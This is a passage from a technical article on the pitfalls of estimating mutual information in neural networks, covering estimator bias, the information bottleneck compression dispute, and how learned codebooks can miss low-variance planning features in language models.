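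Sampling bias could also explain part of the plateau in the web-text experiment, but not all of it. Some scores in those heat maps are as low as 0.37 of the maximum, and a bias common to every cell can't exceed the lowest score. If the maximum were 1 bit, roughly 140,000 samples would produce a bias that large. With several million samples, the bias would be negligible.

### When the estimate comes out too low

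The error runs in the other direction when a researcher measures how much information a layer carries about the network's own input. A layer without added randomness is a deterministic function of the input. Once the input $X$ is known, no uncertainty remains about the layer's activation $T$, and

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid X) = H(T)$$

The supposed measure of shared information is then an entropy, and the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low. The estimate also cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, because $N$ runs can produce at most $N$ different activations.

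Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) demonstrate this with artificial data in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. They drew 1,000 samples of $D$ independent units, each either 0 or 1, and repeated this 20 times for lists of up to 20 units. The true entropy grows linearly with $D$, reaching 20 bits for 20 fair units. The estimate matched it up to about seven or eight units, then fell below it and levelled off near $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits. The formula from the coin example predicts this departure, giving a shortfall of 0.09 bits at seven units, 0.18 at eight and 0.74 at ten.

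Their rule of thumb is that about 800 samples suffice for a layer of seven binary units, and 10,000 for a layer of ten. Activations in a language model almost never repeat, so the estimate measures the size of the dataset. A million different prompts would give 19.9 bits for practically any layer, whether or not the model was trained.

The same set of one-off activations gives too high an estimate when the other variable is simple. Suppose a researcher tabulates raw activations against the couplet endings "night" and "light". Each activation occurs once, with one word, so it appears to determine the word completely. The estimate is the full 1 bit even if the model chose its rhymes at random. Panzeri and Treves describe this failure in recordings of neurons, where every response is slightly different and so seems to identify its stimulus. Compressing the activations into codes avoids both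 failures because the codes repeat, but the resulting estimate describes the codes rather than the raw activations.

### A limit on guarantees

Better estimators might seem to be the answer. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that there is a limit to what any of them can guarantee. They consider methods that take $N$ samples and return a number which, with probability at least 0.99, is no higher than the true mutual information. The method must keep this promise for every possible distribution. For $N$ of at least 50, they show that the number it returns will, with probability at least 0.96, be no more than

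$$2\ln N + 5\ \text{nats}$$

The argument resembles the birthday problem. Suppose all $N$ samples are different. They might come from a distribution with endless possible values and enormous entropy, or from one with a few times $N^2$ equally likely values, because repeats stay rare until the sample is about as large as the square root of the number of values. The second distribution has an entropy of little more than $2\ln N$ nats. No method can tell the two apart from the sample, so a lower bound that must hold for both can't exceed the smaller entropy. Mutual information between discrete variables never exceeds the entropy of either one, so the same limit applies to it. McAllester and Stratos extend the result to continuous variables.

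With a million samples, we can therefore certify at most about 47 bits of mutual information, and certifying 100 bits would take over 90 trillion samples. Two activation vectors, each with hundreds of numbers, could easily share 100 bits, particularly if one layer feeds directly into the other.

A researcher who can justify an assumption about the distribution may be able to prove a higher bound than the theorem otherwise allows. An estimator without any guarantee may still be accurate, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that fits a separate model to each of two entropies and takes the difference. The limit does not apply to upper bounds on entropy. It also does not constrain estimates for the codes in the planning study, because a variable with 64 values can share at most 6 bits, or 4.2 nats, which is less than the limit's constant term alone. Estimates with such a small codebook do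 still need enough runs to fill the table.

### Estimators that do without codes

Several methods work on the activations directly. The oldest in wide use is based on nearest neighbours. For each run, it finds the most similar other runs and uses their distances to estimate how dense the data are around that point, for the two variables together and for each separately. If runs that are close in one variable also tend to be close in the other, the estimate is high. This method doesn't require training a network, but distances become uninformative when each point has hundreds of coordinates.

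MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a network $T(x,y)$ to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs put together at random. It relies on the inequality

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(x,y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\!\left[e^{T(x,y)}\right]$$

The better the network separates the two kinds of pair, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. Because of the exponential, a rare random pair with a very high score can dominate the last term, yet such a pair may never appear in the sample. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, given in the 2018 paper that introduced MINE, that a moderate number of samples is enough. The corrected requirement grows exponentially.

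InfoNCE estimates mutual information by training a network to pick an activation's real partner from a batch of candidates. The estimates vary little from run to run, but they cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With 128 candidates, the estimate is at most 7 bits, however much information the variables share.

Diffusion-based estimators use a technique from image generation. They add noise to the data and train a network to remove it, once for real pairs and once for variables treated as independent. The two sets of corrections differ only where the variables depend on each other, and adding up the squared differences over all noise levels gives the mutual information.

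Newer estimators that require more compute are not always better. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested estimators on data with known mutual information, ranging from simple artificial distributions to pairs of photographs, and concluded that "there is no universal winner". With only a few dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods used a fraction of the compute of MINE and InfoNCE and were more accurate, especially when the true mutual information was high. On raw images, their distance calculations required too much compute to run. MINE and InfoNCE could handle small samples and large representations, as long as the variables shared little information. Diffusion-based estimators were best when mutual information was high and the data had many dimensions, but they needed the most data and tended to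 overestimate without it.

More data did not always help much. On one-dimensional variables, the average error of a small InfoNCE network fell from 2.70 with 100 samples to 1.17 with 1,000, but only to 1.14 with 10,000. Every method also did noticeably worse when the researchers passed the artificial data through a learned distortion that leaves the true mutual information unchanged. Activations have presumably been through many such distortions.

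To choose the right estimator, a researcher studying a language model has to know roughly how much information there is and how complicated the dependence is, which are the things they want to find out. So they also have to provide some evidence that the estimate is reliable.

### Checking an estimate against smaller samples

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose estimating the error from limited data by splitting the data at random into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and calculating the mutual information in every part. If sampling bias is the main problem, the estimate should change linearly with the number of parts, because the leading error is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples in each part. Extending the line back to zero parts gives the value expected from unlimited data.

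Suppose two codes from the horizon experiment truly share 0.5 bits, and we apply the plug-in estimator to 100,000 runs. The estimate is about 0.616 bits on the full sample, 0.732 on halves and 0.848 on thirds. It rises by 0.116 at each step, so subtracting 0.116 from the full-sample estimate recovers the true value of 0.5. This correction doesn't require knowing the number of possible cells or the sign of the bias.

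The scatter between estimates from parts of the same size provides a confidence interval. If the points form a curve, the estimator has not reached the range where the extrapolation holds, and Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend reporting that the estimation failed. They say that the competing neural estimators have no such check for failure.

Neural estimators need further precautions, since a network that trains for too long will memorise the sample, and its estimate will include information that isn't there. Abdelaleem and colleagues set some data aside, stop training when the estimate on those data peaks, and report the estimate on the training data at that point. They also enlarge the network's internal summary of each variable until the estimate stops rising.

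The number of samples needed depends heavily on how many underlying factors connect the two variables. In one test, random networks turned 10 hidden factors into 500 measured numbers on each side, with 4 bits shared between the sides. After the correction, 256 samples were enough for a nearly perfect estimate. When the same 4 bits were spread across 500 hidden factors, even 100,000 samples were not enough. On pairs of noisy handwritten digits that share only which of the ten digits they show, about 16,000 samples gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.3. A kink in the line also indicated that fewer than about 4,000 samples would give too low an estimate.

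Whether activations meet this condition is an open question in each case. A prefix and a later token might be linked mostly by topic, which could take few factors to describe, or by hundreds of weak dependencies that no realistic sample would resolve. A straight line also rules out only one kind of error, so a stable estimate can still be wrong. Another of their tests used fresh data at every step, and all the estimators were still too low for a strongly distorted relationship.

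Neuroscientists use the same extrapolation. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied it to recordings of up to 11,523 neurons, far too many for a full table of responses. They assumed that neurons fire independently of one another once the stimulus is fixed. Under that assumption, the bias grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas in a full table it would roughly double with each one. In their data the corrections were small. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on the assumption, which predicted the correlations well for mice looking at simple gratings but missed strong ones in a salamander's retina.

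### What shuffling removes

A simpler check is to shuffle the decision codes, so that each prefix code is paired with the decision code from a randomly chosen run. Every code remains as common as before, but any real connection between the two lists is gone, so the estimate from the shuffled pairs reflects only the limited sample. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high the estimate can go by chance. If the estimate from the original pairs lies well above that range, the codes are probably dependent.

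Subtracting the shuffled value from the real one is riskier. Panzeri and Treves warn that it can remove far too much when some pairs never occur, because shuffling creates those pairs and so inflates the shuffled value. If each of 256 prefix codes occurs with only 8 of 64 decision codes, all equally often, the true mutual information is 3 bits. With 10,000 runs, the raw estimate would be nearly right at about 3.13 bits, but the shuffled estimate would be about 1.2, so subtracting it would leave just under 2 bits. Stronger dependence tends to mean more impossible pairs, so the subtraction tends to remove the most when the true mutual information is high.

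Panzeri and Treves accept subtracting the shuffled estimate only for the average mutual information between simple discrete labels, and only if every pair can occur. They add that smoothing the data with a neural network first can affect real and shuffled pairs differently, in which case a shuffled estimate near zero does not show that the real estimate is unbiased. For MINE or InfoNCE, the sensible precaution is to retrain the network from scratch on the shuffled pairs.

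Shuffling also doesn't show where a real dependence comes from. Shuffling the labels across all 100 couplets would cut the estimate from 0.278 bits to almost nothing, which shows that the link between label and last word is real. Shuffling them separately within the ghost and sunrise couplets, where the label never varies, would leave the estimate unchanged. The label therefore gives no information about the last word beyond what the subject of the first line already gives. Tests on a real model should also shuffle labels within groups of prompts that have similar lengths and topics.

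These checks matter most for rare harmful events. Even a perfect detector has only 0.011 bits of mutual information with a harmful action that occurs once in a thousand runs. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 runs, ten of them harmful, and sorts the activations into 256 codes that have no connection with the harm. The ten harmful runs will mostly land in different codes, and each of those codes will appear slightly predictive of harm. The estimate will be about 0.005 bits, two fifths of the perfect detector's value, even though the true value is zero. Shuffling the data would give about the same figure, revealing the error. The researcher would need about 170,000 runs, including about 170 harmful ones, to reduce the error to a tenth of the perfect detector's value.

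## What did the dispute over compression in deep networks show?

With enough runs, the sampling error in a mutual information estimate becomes negligible, but the estimate still describes the labels a researcher assigned to the activations. A dispute that began in 2017 shows how much the method of assigning labels can matter. One group plotted mutual information estimates while small networks trained, saw a long decline, and concluded that networks succeed by discarding irrelevant detail about their inputs. A second group replaced one mathematical function in the networks, and most of the decline disappeared. Both groups relied mainly on *binning*, which divides each activation's range into intervals and gives every value in an interval the same label.

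### The information bottleneck

The decline seemed important because of a theory about good summaries. Let $X$ be a network's input, $Y$ the correct answer, and $T$ a summary of the input, such as the activations of one layer. The *information bottleneck* objective looks for the summary that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Each bit that $T$ carries about the input raises the total by 1, and each bit it carries about the answer lowers the total by $\beta$. The best summary therefore keeps what helps predict the answer and little else.

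*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tested this idea on a very small task. The input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, so its entropy was 12 bits. The answer was yes or no, and the input shared about 0.99 bits of information with it. A summary that copies the input scores $12 - 0.99\beta$. One that keeps only the likelier answer scores about $1 - 0.99\beta$, which is 11 lower for any $\beta$. An empty summary scores 0, so keeping the answer is better once $\beta$ is slightly above 1.

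They followed each layer on an *information plane*, which plots estimated $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and estimated $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis. On this task, an ideal layer would finish with $I(X;T)$ at about 1 bit and $I(T;Y)$ at about 0.99 bits. The calculation covered all 4,096 patterns rather than a sample, so sampling bias did not affect the result, and the experiment tests binning unusually cleanly.

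The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, where a unit is one number in a layer's activation. Each hidden unit applied *tanh*, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and used the list of bin numbers across a layer as the layer's label. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, and the layers followed very similar paths across networks.

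For the first few hundred *epochs*, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the answer. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they slowly lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second period the compression phase and believed it was largely responsible for *generalisation*, a network's ability to perform well on inputs outside its training data. They attributed the compression to the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the network makes few errors, the adjustments are mostly noise and the weights drift randomly. They argued that this drift removes detail the task does not require.

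One of their own results fitted this account poorly. When they trained networks on only 5 percent of the patterns, the layers lost information about the answer during the compression phase. The networks were *overfitting*, meaning they had adapted to accidental features of the training examples, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

### A decline produced by tanh and fixed bins

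In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues updated a critique they had presented at the ICLR conference in 2018. They reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced the decline. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using an estimator that adds noise instead of binning.

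To explain the difference, they analysed a network with a single hidden unit, $h = \tanh(wX)$, where $X$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With 30 fixed bins, their formula gives these values for four choices of the weight $w$:

| Weight $w$ | Estimated information about the input |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | 1.15 bits |

At a weight of 0.1, the activations cluster near zero and occupy only a few bins. At 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the estimate is close to its maximum of $\log_2 30$, or 4.91 bits. At 100, nearly every activation is so close to −1 or 1 that it falls in one of the two end bins, so the estimate is little more than 1 bit. But tanh never gives two different inputs exactly the same output, so the unrounded activation determines the input at every weight in the table. If the weight grew during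 training, the estimate would rise and then fall for a long time, whether or not the network was learning anything.

With ReLU and fixed-width bins, half of the inputs give zero, and the outputs for the rest spread over more bins as the weight grows. Each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit to the estimate, which never decreases.

Saxe and colleagues also found networks that both compress and generalise, networks that do neither, and networks that do one without the other, in each direction. Their examples include linear networks, which have no activation function and let researchers calculate mutual information exactly once they assume a level of noise.

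| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network in the original setting | Tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network and a linear network | Linear network in a setting prone to overfitting |

"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" tested whether compression depends on randomness in training by using the whole training set for every weight update instead of random batches. The tanh networks still compressed robustly. The theoretical argument that randomness causes compression also has a gap. Random wandering makes the final weights differ between training runs, whereas $I(X;T)$ concerns how much the inputs differ within one trained network, so uncertainty about the weights does not generally produce uncertainty about the inputs.

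Networks can still lose some kinds of information more than others. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. The layer's information about the useless inputs rose at first and then fell, although its total information about the input did not decline. The fall happened while the network was still learning the useful inputs, not in a separate later phase. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the selective loss that the theory was about.

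### The original authors' reply

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied to the critique during its public review in 2017. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022) quotes them as writing that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The reply included a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks.

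Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), raises a more specific objection. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues set the top of their range at the largest activation in any layer at any point in training, then divided the range into 100 bins. But *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found that maximum activations can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If a layer's largest activation is under a hundredth of the overall maximum, all its activations fall into the lowest bin and the information estimate is 0 bits. As the activations grow, they fill more bins and the estimate rises.

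This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that the original result was right. It means fixed bins can produce a steady rise in a ReLU network, just as they can produce a decline in a tanh network.

Shwartz-Ziv also lists later studies that found compression, some of them with ReLU. But Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 sets of experiments, of which six showed compression, five did not, and nine gave mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the five. He and Geiger also disagree about what a study by Goldfeld and colleagues found. Shwartz-Ziv lists it among those that observed compression with ReLU, while Geiger reports that it observed compression with tanh but not with ReLU. Geiger thinks such tallies have little value, because information planes made with different estimators show different things even when their axes have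 the same labels.

### Why the true value does not move

Suppose an input is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a layer's only unit copies it. If we divide the unit's activation into equal bins to estimate its mutual information with the input, we get 1 bit with two bins, 2 bits with four, and 10 bits with 1,024. By the data-processing inequality, the true value is at least as high as every such estimate. The estimates grow without limit as we narrow the bins, so the true value is infinite.

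Mutual information can be infinite even when a unit doesn't copy its input exactly. Geiger cites a proof that it is infinite in deterministic networks with continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh. Nearly all the networks in the dispute were deterministic.

The original task had only 4,096 possible inputs, which limits the true mutual information to 12 bits. For almost any set of weights, a tanh layer gives each input a different activation, so the true value stayed at 12 bits throughout training, even as the estimate fell. A narrow ReLU layer can be an exception, since it may turn several inputs into all zeros.

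If an estimate changes while the true value stays constant or infinite, the change depends on the bins, or on noise that the researcher added to make the calculation finite. Suppose a unit computes $wX$, with $X$ again following a bell curve of variance 1, and the researcher adds noise of variance 1. The mutual information is then

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + w^2)$$

The mutual information with the input is 0.5 bits when the weight is 1 and 3.33 bits when it is 10. If the next layer in the second network divides by 10, that network has the same outputs as the first. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks like this, which generalise identically but have different mutual information with the input.

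They left open whether such numbers are useful. An estimate with added noise measures how well a layer would withstand that noise, which could be worth knowing. But the noise was not present when the networks were trained or used, so it's unclear why withstanding it should make them more accurate.

### 512 points in four classes

Geiger illustrates the effect of bin width with an imaginary layer of two units, so each input's activations can be plotted as a point on a plane. The 512 inputs, 128 from each of four classes, form one cluster per class. The bins are the cells of a grid over the plane.

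| Width of the bins | Estimated information about the input | Estimated information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the gaps between neighbouring points | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| Wide enough for one cluster but not two | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Wide enough for all the clusters together | 0 bits | 0 bits |

All three rows describe the same network with different bin widths. With the narrowest bins, each of the 512 inputs has its own bin, so knowing the bin gives $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits of information about the input. With medium bins, the bin identifies only which of the 4 classes the input belongs to, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. With the widest bins, every input falls in the same bin, which gives 0 bits.

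If the grid stays fixed during training, halving every activation has the same effect as doubling the bin width, so the estimate for a shrinking layer can fall from 9 bits to 2 and then to 0. The estimate can also fall from 9 bits to 2 if the points of each class draw together while the four clusters stay apart. Geiger calls both changes *geometric compression*. Tighter clusters might be important to how a network classifies, but uniform shrinking probably isn't, since the next layer can undo it by multiplying. The information plane would show the same leftward movement for both, although the true mutual information with the 512 inputs stays at 9 bits throughout.

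With the narrowest bins, the estimate for the class is 2 bits even in an untrained network, just as raw activations that each occur once seem to determine a couplet's last word. So a high value doesn't show that the network has separated the classes in a way its later layers can use.

Binned estimates can also appear to break the data-processing inequality. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of 2 units feeds a layer of 12. Throughout training, the wider layer had more estimated information about the input, even though everything in it had come through the narrow one. Binning discarded more detail from the narrow layer because that layer had fewer possible combinations of bins, but the network itself passed on the unrounded values. An ordering like this is a sign that the estimates are unreliable, because it's impossible for the true values.

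### Attempts to fix the measurement

Chelombiev and colleagues adapted the bins to each layer at every epoch, placing the boundaries so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 scales the boundaries too, so the estimate doesn't change. They also made an adaptive version of the noise-based estimator, in which the noise grows with the layer's largest activation.

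One study used the original 12-digit task and 50 random starting points for each activation function. Some ReLU networks that showed no compression with fixed bins did show it with adaptive ones. But the results varied greatly with the starting weights. In some networks the hidden layers compressed first and then gained information, in others they only gained it, and in others the amount hardly changed. The average over 50 ReLU networks was almost flat. Networks with some other activation functions that have no upper limit did compress on average, so compression doesn't require a function that saturates at both ends.

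Chelombiev and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly related to compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers. Geiger considers the output-layer relationship plausible because a network that becomes more confident in its answers uses fewer distinct output patterns. This relationship only weakly supports the original theory, which was about the hidden layers.

Adaptive bins remove the effect of scale, but they make the curve harder to interpret because the boundaries move at every epoch, so two points on the same curve come from different sets of bins. The bins are also narrowest where activations are most crowded, which can separate values that a fixed grid would put in the same bin.

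Another approach is to change the network so that the mutual information is finite. Geiger reports that Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to the output of every unit while the network was running, which limited the information that reached later layers. In these networks, compression came from inputs of the same class gathering into clusters. The mutual information sometimes rose and fell several times during training. When they constrained the weights to prevent clustering, a network could still classify extremely well.

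Lorenzen and colleagues built the bins into the network by rounding each activation to one of 256 values during training, before passing it to the next layer. Later layers therefore could not use any detail lost in the rounding. On the 12-digit task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. They conclude that the original decline was not just an artefact of the measurement, and that the critics were right about ReLU. Both conclusions apply to networks with coarse rounding. In larger networks, even this rounding left so many possible patterns that the layers lost no information.

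Nothnagel and Geiger object that these estimates are unreliable. A layer of eight units with 256 values each has about $10^{19}$ possible patterns, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would take about $10^{35}$ samples. This is a serious problem for the experiments on handwritten digits, where the images are a sample from a much larger population. It does not seem to apply to the 12-digit task, because Lorenzen and colleagues treat the 4,096 inputs as the whole population. Counting how many inputs produce each pattern gives the exact entropy, regardless of how many patterns are possible.

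Nothnagel and Geiger's own experiments use binary networks, in which each hidden unit gives either 0 or 1. They measured layers of at most ten units, and nearly all of these layers were small enough for the available data. They ran 125 experiments three times each, giving 375 networks, on the 12-digit task and three collections of images. Many of the experiments varied the strength of *weight decay*, which discourages large weights.

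Compression was common in the experiments with weight decay. In a large majority of them, a layer's information about the input ended at least 25 percent below its peak. However, this measure counts any drop from the peak, and in the networks examined most closely, the peak came at the first epoch. Finding such a drop is a much weaker result than finding a separate second phase of training.

The early rise in information about the input may also be partly a product of the bins. An ordinary network usually starts with small weights and small activations, which occupy only a few fixed bins. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that this is why binned estimates start low and then rise. The table for the single tanh unit shows the same effect, with the estimate rising from 2.64 to 4.88 bits as the weight grows from 0.1 to 1. In a binary network, by contrast, random weights produce random patterns of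 0s and 1s, so information about the input starts high.

They then compared each layer's final information about the input with the network's accuracy, across different starting weights and strengths of weight decay. Of the 19 reported comparisons, 12 show a significant tendency for *less* compressed layers to go with higher accuracy, four show the opposite, and three show no clear relationship. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.86 for one design trained on pictures of clothing and −0.76 for another trained on handwritten digits. Their explanation is that a layer can lose information about its input by dropping either irrelevant detail or what the task requires, and the amount of information lost doesn't distinguish between the two.

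### What a falling curve can support

The dispute established that a falling binned estimate doesn't show that a layer of an ordinary deterministic network has lost information about its input. Training doesn't always include a distinct compression phase, and such a phase can occur without random batches. Compression isn't necessary for generalisation either. Geiger points to networks designed to be fully reversible, which classify images very accurately even though the input can be reconstructed from any layer. Shwartz-Ziv answers that such networks may gradually separate relevant from irrelevant detail, so that the last step can discard what is irrelevant. That could be true, but it concerns how a network arranges information rather than how much it retains.

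It's less clear whether tight clusters make a network more accurate or merely accompany accuracy. Geiger thinks clustering by class is plausibly sufficient for good classification, but not necessary. The most reliable measurements also come from tiny layers. Nothnagel and Geiger say that better estimators still would not give reliable results for contemporary networks with the usual amounts of data.

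Much of the original appeal came from interpreting the curve in almost mental terms. Chelombiev and colleagues, for example, write that a penalty on large weights forces layers to "forget" information about the input. Someone who has forgotten a detail can no longer supply it, but a tanh layer's activations could still identify the input after the estimate had fallen. Readers could easily take "forget" to describe the network when it described only the labels.

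The same mistake is possible with planning. Suppose Geiger's 512 inputs are openings of couplets, and his four classes are the words the model will use to complete the rhyme. A researcher who uses medium-width bins finds 2 bits of information about the rhyme word and reports that the model has already chosen it. Another researcher uses very wide bins on the same activations, finds 0 bits, and reports that the model has not looked ahead. Very narrow bins also give an estimate of 2 bits, but they would give 2 bits for any four equal groups of openings.

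A curve of estimated information over distance has a similar problem. Suppose a researcher applies one fixed set of bins to the activations at each later token, and these activations get smaller as the text goes on. They will occupy fewer bins, so the estimated information they share with the opening will tend to fall. This would look like a short planning horizon, even if the opening determined the later activations as precisely as the earlier ones.

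Researchers can check for this by multiplying a layer's activations by a constant and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by the same constant, which leaves every output of a simple network unchanged. If the measured horizon changes, the measurement depends on a scale that doesn't affect the network's outputs. They can also repeat the estimate over a wide range of bin widths and see whether the results stay in the same order. In Geiger's example, the estimate could be anything from 0 to 9 bits depending on the bin width, which researchers could not have seen by using only one width.

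## Do learned codes remove the dependence on binning?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't choose a bin width, because their VQ-VAE learns a codebook from the activations. This fixes some of the worst faults of a fixed grid. But activations with the same code still share a bin, and the boundaries between bins still depend on the size of each feature in the activations. If a plan is a small feature, activations that encode different plans could get the same code.

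### What a codebook improves

A grid bins each number in an activation separately. Even with two bins per number, a vector of 768 numbers has $2^{768}$ cells, so almost every activation would be alone in its cell. A codebook with 64 entries has 64 cells regardless of the vector's length, and training places them where activations occur, so the same codes recur often enough to count. Training also adapts the cells to the scale of the activations, which keeps a layer with small values from falling entirely into one bin, as could happen in ReLU layers with fixed bins.

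The data-processing inequality still applies to learned codes, so the true mutual information between codes is only a lower bound on the information the activations share, and a value near zero is no evidence that a plan is absent. Encoding can also change how tokens rank, because the activations at one token can share more information with the prefix than those at another while their codes share less.

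### How squared error can drop a plan

The main term in the VQ-VAE's training objective is the squared reconstruction error. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) points out that an arbitrary choice of error measure is in effect an arbitrary choice of features. Squared error favours features with large variance.

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. One represents something irrelevant to the plan, such as the length of the prompt, and is uniformly distributed with a variance of 100. The other represents the plan, and is +0.1 if the model will end the line with "night" and −0.1 if it will end it with "light". The two words are equally likely, so this coordinate has a variance of 0.01. The activation determines the word, so their mutual information is 1 bit.

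Now compress the activation into one of $K$ codes, arranged in a regular grid. If all $K$ codes divide up the nuisance, its squared error falls to $100/K^2$. The plan's full 0.01 remains, because the best single guess for it is 0. If the codes also record the plan, only $K/2$ are left for the nuisance under each plan value, and its error is $100/(K/2)^2 = 400/K^2$. Recording the plan therefore lowers the total error only if

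$$\frac{400}{K^2} < \frac{100}{K^2} + 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad K > \sqrt{30{,}000} \approx 173$$

With 64 codes, the error is 0.034 without the plan and 0.098 with it, so the best grid does not encode the plan, and the code has 0 bits of mutual information with the rhyme. With 256 codes, the error is 0.0115 without the plan and 0.0061 with it, so the best grid encodes the plan.

More nuisance coordinates make this much worse. With two, each gets $\sqrt{K}$ intervals and has an error of $100/K$:

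| Nuisance coordinates | Error without the plan | Error with the plan | Codes needed to favour the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100/K^2 + 0.01$ | $400/K^2$ | about 170 |
| 2 | $200/K + 0.01$ | $400/K$ | 20,000 |
| 3 | $300/K^{2/3} + 0.01$ | $476/K^{2/3}$ | about 2.3 million |

The prefix codebook in the planning study has 256 entries. A trained VQ-VAE isn't restricted to a grid, so it might keep part of a plan with fewer codes. Its extra penalties spread the codes out, but they don't favour features that predict later text.

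Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, prove that a linear compression of one variable can have the lowest possible squared error and still lose all the information that variable shares with another, however much they share. Their proof uses a variable with a large coordinate unrelated to the other variable and a smaller one correlated with it. If the compression can keep only one number, minimizing squared error means keeping the large coordinate, which discards the shared information.

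### Rescaling changes the code

Rescaling activations may change the mutual information between their learned codes, because a VQ-VAE gives many activations the same code and its training depends on scale. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that rescaling cannot arbitrarily distort their measure because invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, but that invariance applies to the information between the activations themselves.

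In the example with one nuisance coordinate, suppose the network makes the plan coordinate ten times larger and the next layer divides it by ten. The outputs don't change, and the activation still shares 1 bit with the rhyme. But the plan's variance is now 1, and the number of codes needed drops from about 173 to about 17. With 64 codes, the best grid then records the plan, and the measured information rises from 0 bits to 1.

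The researchers do normalise the activations at each token and layer before encoding them, which should remove differences in overall size, but differences between directions within a vector can remain. Even giving every coordinate a variance of 1 might not remove them. If the network stores the nuisance plus the plan in one number and the nuisance minus the plan in another, both numbers have a variance of 100.01. Normalising divides both by the same amount, so the nuisance still has 10,000 times the variance of the plan.

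### What the reconstruction errors imply

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report how well the decoder rebuilds the activations. They divide the length of the difference between the original and rebuilt vectors by the length of the original:

| Task | Error for the prefix | Error for a later state |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Short paths | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Long paths | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Squaring these figures gives the approximate share of squared magnitude that the codes fail to reproduce: 22, 56 and 35 percent for the prefixes, and 4, 23 and 24 percent for the later states. The researchers emphasise that this compression is extreme. On short paths, one of 256 labels replaces an average of 591,360 numbers. They reasonably take the errors as evidence that the codes are not trivial, although a decoder can also lower its error by reproducing an average that all the activations share.

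The errors don't measure whether the codes kept a plan. In the example with one nuisance coordinate, the best grid of 64 codes has an error of 0.019 but no information about the rhyme. A two-entry codebook that recorded only the plan would have an error of almost exactly 1 and the full bit of information. Even the lowest error in the study, 0.21, is over 400 times the plan's share of squared magnitude in the example. The short-path prefixes have the highest error, yet their codes produced the highest ratio of information about the unused correct route to information about the decoy.

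The two path-finding errors aren't directly comparable either. For long paths, the researchers gave the prefix encoder only about a third of the layers and left out comma positions. The figure of 0.59 doesn't count any information lost by doing this, though much of that information probably also appears in the layers they kept, since each layer adds to the vector it receives.

### Large features are not always the important ones

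Squared error would be a good guide if networks gave their most important features the most variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether they do. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary digits to report the value of one digit, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is harder. The network did both perfectly on new lists.

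In the layer just before the output, however, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). The activations formed two clusters when plotted along the two directions with the most variance, and these clusters depended only on the easy feature. A small codebook trained on this layer would probably miss the hard feature, which is half of what the network computes. Part of the gap in variance came from the order of learning, and training the hard feature first narrowed it.

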